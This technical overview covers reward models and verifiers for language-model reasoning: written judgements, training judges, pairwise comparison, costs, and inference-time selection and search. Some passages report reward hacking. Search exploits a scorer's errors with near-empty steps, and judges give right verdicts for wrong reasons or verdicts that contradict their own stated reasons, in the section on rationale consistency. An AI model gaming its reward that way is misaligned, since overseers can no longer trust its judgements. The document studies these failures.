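The simplest way to get a score from a written judgement is to ask the reward model for a verdict in a fixed format, such as "correct" or "incorrect" inside a box, and have a program extract it. The score is then 1 or 0, which means many solutions tie.

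The probability behind the verdict gives a finer score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) introduced a model, GenRM, that answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and took the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score. In its most basic version GenRM writes nothing else, and in the fuller version it writes out a step-by-step check before answering. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used a similar method for ThinkPRM, a generative PRM. They let it write up to 8,192 tokens, appended the words "Is the solution correct?" and computed:

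*r* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.90, the score is 0.0625.

This score depends on what the model writes, and on another attempt it may miss the bad expansion. Developers can sample several assessments and average their scores or take a vote. Suppose four assessments of the algebra give 0.06, 0.03, 0.95 and 0.04. The average is 0.27, and a vote rejects the solution by three to one. Sampling more assessments reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the assessments share. When Khalifa and colleagues averaged four assessments instead of using one, accuracy in beam search rose by more than 5 points with their smallest model. When a larger model was used to choose among finished solutions, eight assessments worked about as well as four.

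ThinkPRM also has two reported weaknesses. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank solutions that all look right. Once it has marked one step as incorrect, it also becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect, so a single error can lead it to reject a correct solution.

### Training on written checks

An ordinary reasoning model can act as a judge without further training, but it is unreliable. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could move a judge's F1 score by 3 to 4 points. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs gave no usable verdict on 13% to 19% of solutions. Some judges started solving the problem themselves, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

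To make ThinkPRM, the team had a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels described in the previous section. They kept a check only if it followed the required format, stayed under 4,096 tokens and agreed with the human label on every step. A thousand checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, were enough to fine-tune the 14-billion-parameter model, which took an hour and a half on one GPU.

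On the two hardest sets in ProcessBench, its F1 rose from 72.8 to 87.3 and from 67.8 to 85.7, and the share of unusable outputs fell to 2.3%. These figures are not comparable with the ProcessBench scores in the previous section, because the task here was to give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which is easier than finding the first wrong step.

The quality of the filter mattered more than the number of checks. In a variant, the team ignored the step labels and kept any check whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. This left 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the model trained on them was clearly worse at guiding a search. A check can pass the looser filter even if it misjudges some steps, and the model then learns to imitate those mistakes.

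### Training on verdicts

Reinforcement learning removes the need for example checks. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained judges to read a question and two responses, write out their reasoning and name the better response. A judge receives a reward of +1 if it picks the response labelled as better and −1 otherwise. The paper used GRPO, which compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt. Suppose the judge writes eight assessments of one pair and five reach the right verdict. The average reward is 0.25, so the rewards for the five correct assessments are 0.75 above average and those for the other three are 1.25 below. The update makes the correct assessments more likely and the others less likely.

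Every part of an assessment receives the same reward, so training also reinforces bad arguments that happen to reach the right verdict.

After training, a 32-billion-parameter judge used words that signal self-checking in 63% of its assessments, up from 53% before. The share in which it broke the problem down and worked through it directly fell from 17% to 8%. These counts are based on keywords such as "wait", so they are a better measure of how the judge words its assessments than of how it reasons.

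StepWiser applies the same approach to steps. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the judge assesses one chunk of a solution at a time, and its reward depends on a label that uses sampled continuations to estimate how much the chunk changed the policy's success rate. These labels have the same weakness as other Monte Carlo labels. In the invented counts from the previous section, the success rate rises from 2 in 8 to 8 in 8 at the invalid line 2*x* = 8, so training would reward the judge for approving that line. The labels also take a lot of compute. Preparing the training data took 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

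DeepSeek-GRM, from DeepSeek, targets a wider range of tasks. It first writes principles for judging the particular question, then critiques the responses against them and gives each response its own score. Its training begins with supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs and continues with GRPO, so the principles are part of what the reward shapes. Developers can sample many sets of principles and critiques and combine the scores. (Written criteria of this kind, called rubrics, matter most for work with no answer key.)

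DeepSeek-GRM did much worse than the Reward Reasoning Model at picking the correct one of two answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. A 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM was right 63.6% of the time with 32 votes per pair, while the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model was right 80.7% of the time with a single assessment. The base models and training data differed, so the gap does not show that self-written principles are the weaker method.

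### Does writing help?

The fairest test compares a generative and a discriminative reward model built on the same base model. Liu and colleagues collected the results below, in which each reward model selects answers or guides a search. Asterisks mark values they read from published figures.

| Generative model | Task | Solutions or beams | Discriminative accuracy (%) | Generative accuracy (%) |
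|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRM | Algorithmic puzzles | 32 solutions | 37.0* | 45.3 |
| GenRM | GSM8K | 16 solutions | 91.0* | 93.4 |
| GenRM | MATH500 | 32 solutions | 39.0* | 44.6 |
| GenRM | MMLU (general knowledge) | 32 solutions | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| ThinkPRM | MATH500 | 32 solutions | 80.0* | 87.0* |
| ThinkPRM | AIME 2024 | 8 solutions | 30.0* | 33.0* |
| ThinkPRM | MATH500 | 16 beams | 65.0* | 68.0* |
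| ThinkPRM | GPQA (physics only) | 32 solutions | 64.0* | 73.0* |
| ThinkPRM | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32 solutions | 62.0* | 66.0* |

The generative model scores higher in every row, but several of the margins are uncertain. The ThinkPRM rows for MATH500 use only 100 of the 500 problems, so a lead of 7 points is about seven problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3 points is one problem. The table's values are also approximate. Khalifa and colleagues report a lead of 8 points on physics and about 5 in beam search, where the table implies 9 and 3. Outside AIME and beam search, they chose answers by a vote weighted by ThinkPRM's scores, so agreement among the solutions also contributed to the results.

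The discriminative model was trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K's training set, about 90 times as many as ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM still did better, most likely because its base model had already learned to reason at length in writing, an ability that a model that outputs only a number cannot make much use of. However, the comparison held the number of solutions fixed, not the amount of computation. The tokens ThinkPRM used for checking could have been used to generate more solutions instead.

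*Reward Reasoning Model* also trained judges on the same pairs and base models to give a verdict immediately. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two responses, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 90.0% with written reasoning and 79.5% without, and the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 98.3% and 90.9%. On other kinds of questions, judges with written reasoning sometimes did worse. The smaller judge scored 80.7% with it and 85.5% without on safety questions, and the larger one scored 81.1% and 85.1% on difficult chat questions. Written reasoning seems to help when there is something to work out, and much less when the choice depends on a preference.

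### Better solvers are usually better judges

If the written working improves the verdict, models that solve problems well should also judge solutions well. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models from 2024 and 2025. They measured how often each model solved competition mathematics and programming problems, then asked it to judge whether other solutions were correct. The table below shows seven of the ten models. The column for mathematics solved gives the mean of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 scores.

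| Model | Maths solved (%) | Maths judged correctly (%) | Code solved (%) | Code judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 75.8 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0 | 81.9 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 71.1 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5 | 73.6 | 27.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, short reasoning | 24.9 | 69.4 | 25.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 75.3 | 29.5 | 69.8 |
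| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 65.9 |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two abilities is 0.96 for code but only 0.59 for mathematics. The mathematics figure rises to 0.80 without GPT-4o, which solved 12% of the AIME problems but judged mathematics better than every model in the test except o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's training data were unusual or that OpenAI trained it specifically to judge.

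The two Qwen3-8B rows, which come from the same model, fit a simple link between solving problems and judging solutions just as poorly. Long reasoning nearly tripled the share of mathematics problems the model solved, but its accuracy in judging mathematics rose by less than 2 points. Its accuracy in judging code rose by almost 12 points.

A correlation across models also doesn't show whether learning to solve problems improves judging. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues that suggests it can, since reinforcement learning on problem-solving also made a model better at assessing steps. The ten models are now well behind the best available, so the table is better evidence of the pattern than of how well current models judge.

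### Comparing two solutions

Judging two solutions side by side is often easier than judging one alone. *GenSelect* (2025) cites evidence that even leading models can be weak at checking a single solution but find errors more reliably when they compare responses. If one solution expands 2(*x* + 3) to 2*x* + 3 and the other to 2*x* + 6, the model can see which step to check.

A comparison picks the better of two solutions, but best-of-N needs the best of many. Comparing every pair among *N* solutions takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 judgements, which is 496 for 32 solutions. A knockout tournament takes *N* − 1, or 31. After comparing every pair, developers can convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess, to give each solution a score. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested both methods on eight solutions per problem. The 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.3% with Elo ratings and 90.0% with a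 knockout, so the extra comparisons improved the result by only 0.3 percentage points.

Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which solution comes first in the prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, this position bias varies between judges and tasks and is worst when the two solutions are close in quality, which is when a comparison should be most useful. A common precaution, which doubles the number of judge calls, is to run each comparison in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie.

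The verdicts may not form a consistent ranking either, since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Separate scores cannot produce such a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked. In a knockout among these three solutions, whichever one sits out the first round wins. If A and B meet first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. Comparing every pair at least reveals the cycle, because each solution ends with one win and one loss.

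### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, but a free-form mathematics answer is much harder to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models solving MATH problems rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, whereas judges often picked the better response but gave a flawed critique.

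Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges' reasons match those of human experts. They took comparisons for which experts had explained their preferences and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and another language model matched these reasons to the experts' points, using each reason at most once. Their score, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that were matched by the judge's reasons.

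Among 19 recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models preferred the right response. o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini praised the chosen response for its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking the character counts.

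Training a Qwen3 model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a second reward, between 0 and 1, for matching the experts' points and listing them early. The judge therefore got no reward for a wrong verdict and little for a right one without good reasons. With this combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to write good ones and then give verdicts that contradicted them.

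The judge's verdicts improved along with its reasons. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0% when trained with the verdict reward and 79.1% with the combined reward. Some of that gain may come from extra information, because an expert's list of flaws contains much more than a single preference does. The gain in rationale consistency was also smaller on creative writing, a type of task outside the training data, where the score rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

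Wang and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model behaving well in training to hide other aims. The experiment doesn't test for that. The score also measures only agreement with experts. It gives a judge no credit for finding a real flaw the experts missed, and a judge can list all the right points without basing its verdict on them.

### What a judgement costs

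Liu and colleagues gathered efficiency comparisons from several papers. In the one with the smallest gap, scoring 1,000 samples took 18.7 seconds with a discriminative model and 92.5 seconds with a generative one, about five times as long. In another, the discriminative model took under 0.1 seconds per task and the generative one over 10 seconds, more than 100 times as long. The largest ratios, about 900 and 1,100, are based only on output tokens, with one judge producing a single token and the other 900 to 1,100. The difference in time is probably smaller, because both judges must also read the problem and the solutions.

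At 900 tokens per judgement, a knockout tournament among 32 solutions takes about 28,000 tokens, and comparing every pair takes about 446,000.

Many comparisons are easy, however, so a cascade uses written judgements only for the rest. If a simple score takes 1 unit of compute, a written judgement takes 100, and one case in five needs both, the average is 21 units. Liu and colleagues suggest using a small discriminative model to filter or rank most candidates and sending only uncertain, high-stakes or top-ranked ones to a generative judge.

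Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a cascade into one model. Their judge first outputs a single token, A or B, and the system measures its confidence from the probabilities of the two:

*c* = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

The first verdict stands if *c* is at least 5, which means the model assigns its choice at least 148 times the probability of the alternative (e<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148). Otherwise, the model writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict. To stop the reflection from just repeating the first choice, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on every pair twice, once with A as the forced first verdict and once with B, and rewarded only the final verdict.

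| Version of CAMEL | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reflects when uncertain | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Reflecting only when the model was uncertain kept about 70% of the average gain. The rest was lost on pairs where the first verdict was confident but wrong, because those never reach the written check. Raising the threshold catches more of these pairs but requires more written checks, and an input that makes the model very confident in a wrong answer will still avoid the check.

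## Selecting answers and guiding search at inference time

A policy can generate many solutions to a new question, but the user usually wants one. A reward model can help select, search for or revise solutions without changing the policy's parameters, but this uses computation that could instead generate more solutions for a majority vote. Majority voting is therefore the baseline that any scorer has to beat.

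### Voting, best-of-N and weighted voting

Suppose a policy writes five solutions to a problem and a reward model scores them:

| Solution | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 |
| 3 | A | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.9 |
| 5 | B | 0.6 |

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns A by three votes to two. Best-of-N returns B, because solution 4 has the highest score. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer, and it also returns B, with a total of 1.5 against 0.9 for A.

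Best-of-N and weighted voting disagree when a single solution has an unusually high score. If a sixth solution gave answer C and scored 0.95, best-of-N would return C, but weighted voting would still return B. Weighted voting is therefore less vulnerable to an isolated scoring error, but it usually rejects a correct answer that only one solution reaches.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the accuracy of weighted voting approaches a limit as the number of solutions grows. At that limit, an answer's total is proportional to how often the policy gives it multiplied by its average score. With the frequencies in the table, A gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and B gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. A correct answer that appears in 5% of solutions beats a wrong one that appears in 50% only if its average score is more than ten times as high. The paper also shows that, roughly speaking, this limit is higher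 than that of majority voting whenever the reward model scores correct solutions higher on average. This condition is easy to meet and doesn't guarantee a large gain.

Liu and colleagues list newer rules that combine frequency and score in other ways. Best-of-Majority considers only answers that come up often and have high scores. Majority-of-the-Bests estimates which answer best-of-N would return most often over repeated draws, and returns that answer.

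### Combining step scores

With a PRM, the rule for combining step scores into one number can change the winner:

| Rule | Steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | Steps scored 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.7 | First solution |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.7 | Second solution |
| Product | 0.219 | 0.240 | Second solution |

The product also depends on the number of steps. If the second solution took five steps at 0.7 instead of four, its product would fall to 0.168 and it would lose. A trace of 200 steps, each scored 0.99, has a product of only 0.13, so the rule is awkward for models that reason at length.

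The appropriate rule depends on what the step scores measure. If each score is the probability that a single step is correct, a 0.3 in the middle means that step is probably wrong, and the last score doesn't reflect this. If the scores are values (the chance of reaching the right answer from that point), the last one is the most up-to-date estimate, and multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. In the algebra example, the invented Monte Carlo values were 0.25, 1 and 1. The last-step rule gives that solution a score of 1, which fits its correct answer, while the minimum gives it 0.25, which better reflects its faulty algebra.

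Practice has roughly followed this distinction. Lightman and colleagues, who trained on human judgements of correctness, multiplied the step scores. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a PRM on Monte Carlo labels and found that using the last step's score worked best. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by the Qwen team in which the best rule varied from one PRM to another, so developers have to test the rules on each PRM.

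### Coverage and what a scorer makes of it

Sampling more solutions from a policy raises the chance that at least one is right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of problems with at least one right solution. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts include a right one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *p* = 1%, this is 63% with 100 attempts and almost 100% with 1,000.

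Brown and colleagues had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition problems. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.44% with 10,000. They then picked one answer per problem by majority vote, and by best-of-N and weighted voting with a reward model that ranked highly on the reasoning questions in RewardBench. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised its accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

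Majority voting stops improving with more samples because rare correct solutions don't change the most common answer. A reward model could in principle find them, but more samples also bring more wrong solutions that it scores highly. Suppose that 1% of solutions are right and all of these get the top score, but so do 1% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 solutions, about ten right ones and ten wrong ones tie for first place, so best-of-N is right about half the time. With 10,000 solutions, about 100 of each tie, so the success rate is the same.

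The solutions contained evidence that a better scorer could have used. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached correct answers to GSM8K problems and found that the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. Of the 15 solutions to the problems that the model solved least often, 11 were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key.

When a program can check each attempt, a model can solve a problem as long as one of its attempts is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, as judged by each repository's own tests. However, for 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code.

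A scorer may also miss correct answers among the samples because it was trained on another policy's solutions. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and used it to score solutions from Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors. The researchers suspected this was because the two models' solutions differed, so they switched to Monte Carlo labels on PaLM 2's own solutions.

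### Extra solutions or extra checks

Comparisons between generative and discriminative reward models often hold the number of solutions fixed and leave out the tokens spent on checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both. If writing a solution costs 1 unit and writing a check costs λ units, then *S* solutions with *V* checks each cost:

*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

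In the main experiment, a check could be twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. Generating a solution and checking it 32 times therefore took 65 units of compute, compared with 1 unit for a solution without checks.

At a fixed number of solutions, the generative verifier looked efficient, because it matched majority voting with a quarter as many. At equal compute the result reversed, and it needed eight times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy. The pattern held for other models and tests:

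| Model that solves and checks | Test | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to check | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to check | GPQA | – | 2.5% at 256× |
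| QwQ-32B, prompted to check | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

On MATH, voting with the 8B model stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Up to that point, generating more solutions is a better use of compute than checking them, and beyond it only checking still helps. Checking helped more on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. The smaller gains in the table are less certain than they look because the GPQA test used only 64 questions and AIME 2025 has only 30. A gain of 2.5% is fewer than two questions on GPQA and less than one on AIME.

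For budgets large enough to make checking worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide compute between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to *C*<sup>0.57</sup>, where *C* is the compute budget, and the best number of checks per solution grew in proportion to *C*<sup>0.39</sup>. A budget ten times larger is therefore best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions, with about 2.5 times as many checks of each.

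These results apply to verifiers that generate text. A discriminative model only processes each solution, which takes little compute compared with generating one, so the main concern for these models is accuracy.

Accuracy is a problem for written judgements too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests how much a judge improves another model's output on mathematics, code and instruction following. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the reranking task, each judge chose among ten responses, one of them greedy (written by always taking the most likely next token) and the others sampled. Their measure, normalised helpfulness, is:

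*h* = (*p*<sub>judge</sub> − *p*<sub>greedy</sub>) / (*p*<sub>oracle</sub> − *p*<sub>greedy</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>oracle</sub> is the result of always choosing the best response. If the greedy response is right 60% of the time, a perfect choice is right 80% of the time and the judge's choice is right 63% of the time, then *h* is 0.15. A negative value means the developer would have done better to use the greedy response.

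The best judge scored 0.177, less than a fifth of the possible improvement, compared with 0.113 for the best ORM and −0.193 for random choice. No judge reliably beat a majority vote on mathematics, and on code most produced worse results than the greedy response. Judges did better when they compared responses in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons for ten responses. When they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, they gave so many top ratings that the choice often depended on how ties were broken. All ten judges are older than the judges trained by reinforcement learning that the previous section describes, so newer judges may well do better.

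### When more samples make the answer worse

In the earlier example with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in first place, extra samples made no difference. They lower accuracy when some wrong solutions score higher than any right one. Suppose one solution in 200 is wrong but gets the highest score. The chance that at least one such solution appears is 4% among 8 samples and 92% among 512, and best-of-N picks it whenever it appears. Cobbe and colleagues suggested this explanation for the decline in their experiment.

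*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) turns this into a bound. It constructs a case in which a bad response has an inflated score, so that best-of-N loses quality whenever the response is in the sample. In that case the expected loss is at least:

*c* × min{1, √(*N*ε²)}

where *c* is a constant and ε² is the reward model's average squared error. If ε is 0.05, the minimum is 0.1 with 4 samples, 0.5 with 100 and 1 with 400. The bound describes a bad case, not a typical one, but it shows that a small average error cannot protect best-of-N by itself.

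One response to the problem is pessimism, which means lowering the score of any solution the reward model may be misjudging. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate that risk with a second, small network. They run the policy's ordinary solutions through the reward model and train the network to predict the reward model's internal features from the text. It predicts well on solutions like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error α serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Selection then uses:

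*r*<sub>pessimistic</sub> = *r* − λα

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a strange solution with a score of 2.5 and an error of 3 gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. It ranks below an ordinary solution with a score of 1.2 and an error of 0.5, which gets 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.

They tested this on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any *N*, followed by the accuracy at *N* = 512:

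| Test | Reward model only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests, although the small network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most familiar-looking solution without using the reward model (middle column) worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. These experiments therefore show that the penalty helps when the reward model is poor, and it might help a good one less.

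The penalty can also favor wrong answers on hard problems, because the correct solution may be unusual while a common mistake looks familiar.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies pessimism differently. Yu and colleagues describe its method as using rejection sampling to keep the selected responses close to the policy's normal output. They accept its theoretical guarantees but consider it too conservative in practice, because it penalises every unusual response equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

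### Beam search

Best-of-N generates every solution in full, even one that goes wrong in its first line. Beam search uses a PRM to stop bad solutions early. In Snell and colleagues' version, the policy generates *N* candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best *N*/*M*. The policy then generates *M* next steps from each of these, bringing the total back to *N*, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished.

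Here are two rounds on 2(*x* + 3) = 14, with *N* = 4, *M* = 2 and invented scores:

| Round | Continues from | Candidate step | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2*x* + 3 = 14 | 0.20 | No |
| 1 | – | 2*x* + 6 = 14 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | – | *x* + 3 = 7 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 1 | – | 2*x* + 6 = 28 | 0.10 | No |
| 2 | 2*x* + 6 = 14 | 2*x* = 8 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | 2*x* + 6 = 14 | 2*x* = 20 | 0.05 | No |
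| 2 | *x* + 3 = 7 | *x* = 4 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | *x* + 3 = 7 | *x* = 10 | 0.05 | No |

The search never spends a second step on the faulty expansion.

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with weighted best-of-N on 500 MATH problems. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-N. They then sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often PaLM 2 solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

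They attribute this to beam search optimising the PRM's score more strongly than best-of-N does, since it selects at every step. On easy problems the policy usually succeeds anyway, so the extra selection mostly amplifies the PRM's mistakes. On harder problems, beam search finds solutions that the policy would rarely write on its own. Some of the exploitation was visible in the solutions, which sometimes ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps or were only one or two steps long.

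Choosing the search method by problem difficulty and compute budget nearly matched best-of-N's accuracy with a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per problem. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

Permanently discarding candidates is also risky when the policy can correct its own mistakes. A trace that wrongly expands 2(*x* + 3) = 14 to 2*x* + 3 = 14 may continue with "wait, the 2 multiplies both terms", but beam search may drop it before it reaches that correction. This fits Gan and colleagues' finding that removing the repair probability from their PRM hurt beam search more than best-of-N, which selects among finished traces.

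### Search that can go back

Other algorithms keep abandoned branches and can return to them. In Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), each node is a partial solution. The algorithm moves down from the problem to a promising node, has the policy write a new step from it, and estimates the new node's value with a reward model or by finishing the solution. It then updates the average value of every node on the path.

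To decide where to go next, the algorithm must balance branches that look good against branches it has barely tried. A common rule picks the branch with the highest value of:

*Q* + *c*√(ln *n*<sub>parent</sub> / *n*)

*Q* is the branch's average value so far, *n* is the number of visits to it, *n*<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to the node above, and *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose one first step has an average of 0.7 after ten visits and another has 0.5 after two. With *c* = 1 their totals are 1.20 and 1.61, so the search tries the second again. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, so if the results stay poor, the search returns to the first. One mistakenly low score therefore delays a branch but doesn't eliminate it.

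A* search also keeps unexplored branches open. It ranks each partial solution by adding a score for the steps taken so far to an estimated score for the steps that remain, so the search depends heavily on that estimate. Liu and colleagues describe a method called Q* that gets the estimate from a trained value model and combines it with a PRM.

Liu and colleagues recommend beam search when speed matters and backtracking for complex tasks in which errors have serious consequences. Snell and colleagues give a reason to expect less from MCTS, arguing that its random exploration is mainly useful for learning a value function, which a trained PRM already is. They tested a simplified version, lookahead search, in which the policy writes up to *k* further steps from each candidate and the PRM scores the result. This takes *k* + 1 times as much compute as beam search, and with equal compute it generally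 did worse than the other methods. Backtracking can make up for scattered errors in the scores, but if the PRM consistently overrates a certain kind of step, a more thorough search will only find more steps of that kind.

### Why unfinished solutions are harder to score

Partial solutions are harder to score than finished ones. A scorer can test the answer in a finished solution, for example by substituting *x* = 4 into the original equation. A partial solution has no answer to test, so the scorer has to predict what the policy will do next, and even a correct step may not lead to a solution. Search also relies on many such predictions in a row. If each round of pruning keeps a good branch with probability 0.95, the branch survives ten rounds only about 60% of the time.

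JETTS also measured this. In its beam search task, a judge compared ten partial solutions at each step and kept five. Normalised helpfulness, averaged over models and datasets, was:

| Scorer | Choosing among finished responses | Guiding beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | – | 0.195 |
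| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

Beam search leaves out instruction following, so scores can be safely compared only within a column. In beam search, a PRM with 7 billion parameters beat judges ten times its size. Unlike the judges, it had been trained to score partial solutions. It also takes far less compute to run, because a judge needs up to 45 comparisons at every step.

Incomplete text may be part of what makes partial candidates hard to judge, so Zhou and colleagues tried finishing each candidate with a greedy completion before judging it. On mathematics, this improved seven of the ten judges and the PRM, sometimes doubling or tripling their helpfulness, and slightly hurt the other three judges. On code, it helped five judges and hurt five. Judges that were good at choosing among finished responses tended to benefit, while weaker ones often did better with the fragments, perhaps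 because shorter text is easier to judge.

### Repairing a solution

A system can try to fix a faulty solution instead of discarding it. Snell and colleagues trained a model to do this on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At test time, the model wrote a chain of attempts, each conditioned on the most recent ones, and its accuracy gradually rose along the chain. But the earlier attempts in the training sequences were always wrong, and the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The team therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose an answer from the whole chain instead of taking the last attempt.

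With that safeguard, revising in sequence was slightly better than writing the same number of independent solutions. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of the two worked best on harder ones. This may be because a first attempt at an easy problem is usually nearly right, while a hard problem may need a different approach.

A PRM can make revision more precise. Liu and colleagues' StepCo uses a PRM to find the faulty step, then prompts the policy to correct it. In the algebra example, the PRM would need to flag 2*x* + 3 = 14. A PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels might flag nothing, and one that flagged only the last line would prompt the policy to change a correct answer. CodePRM, a similar method from Zheng and colleagues, detects and corrects faulty intermediate code.

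In reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD), a small model drafts each step and a PRM scores it. If the step passes, the small model continues to the next one. If it fails, a larger, stronger model rewrites it. Suppose a step takes 1 unit of compute with the small model and 10 with the large one, and the PRM rejects a fifth of the drafts. The average is then 3 units per step plus the compute for scoring, compared with 10 if the large model wrote every step. The saving disappears if the PRM rejects too many drafts, and the small model's mistakes remain if it accepts too many.

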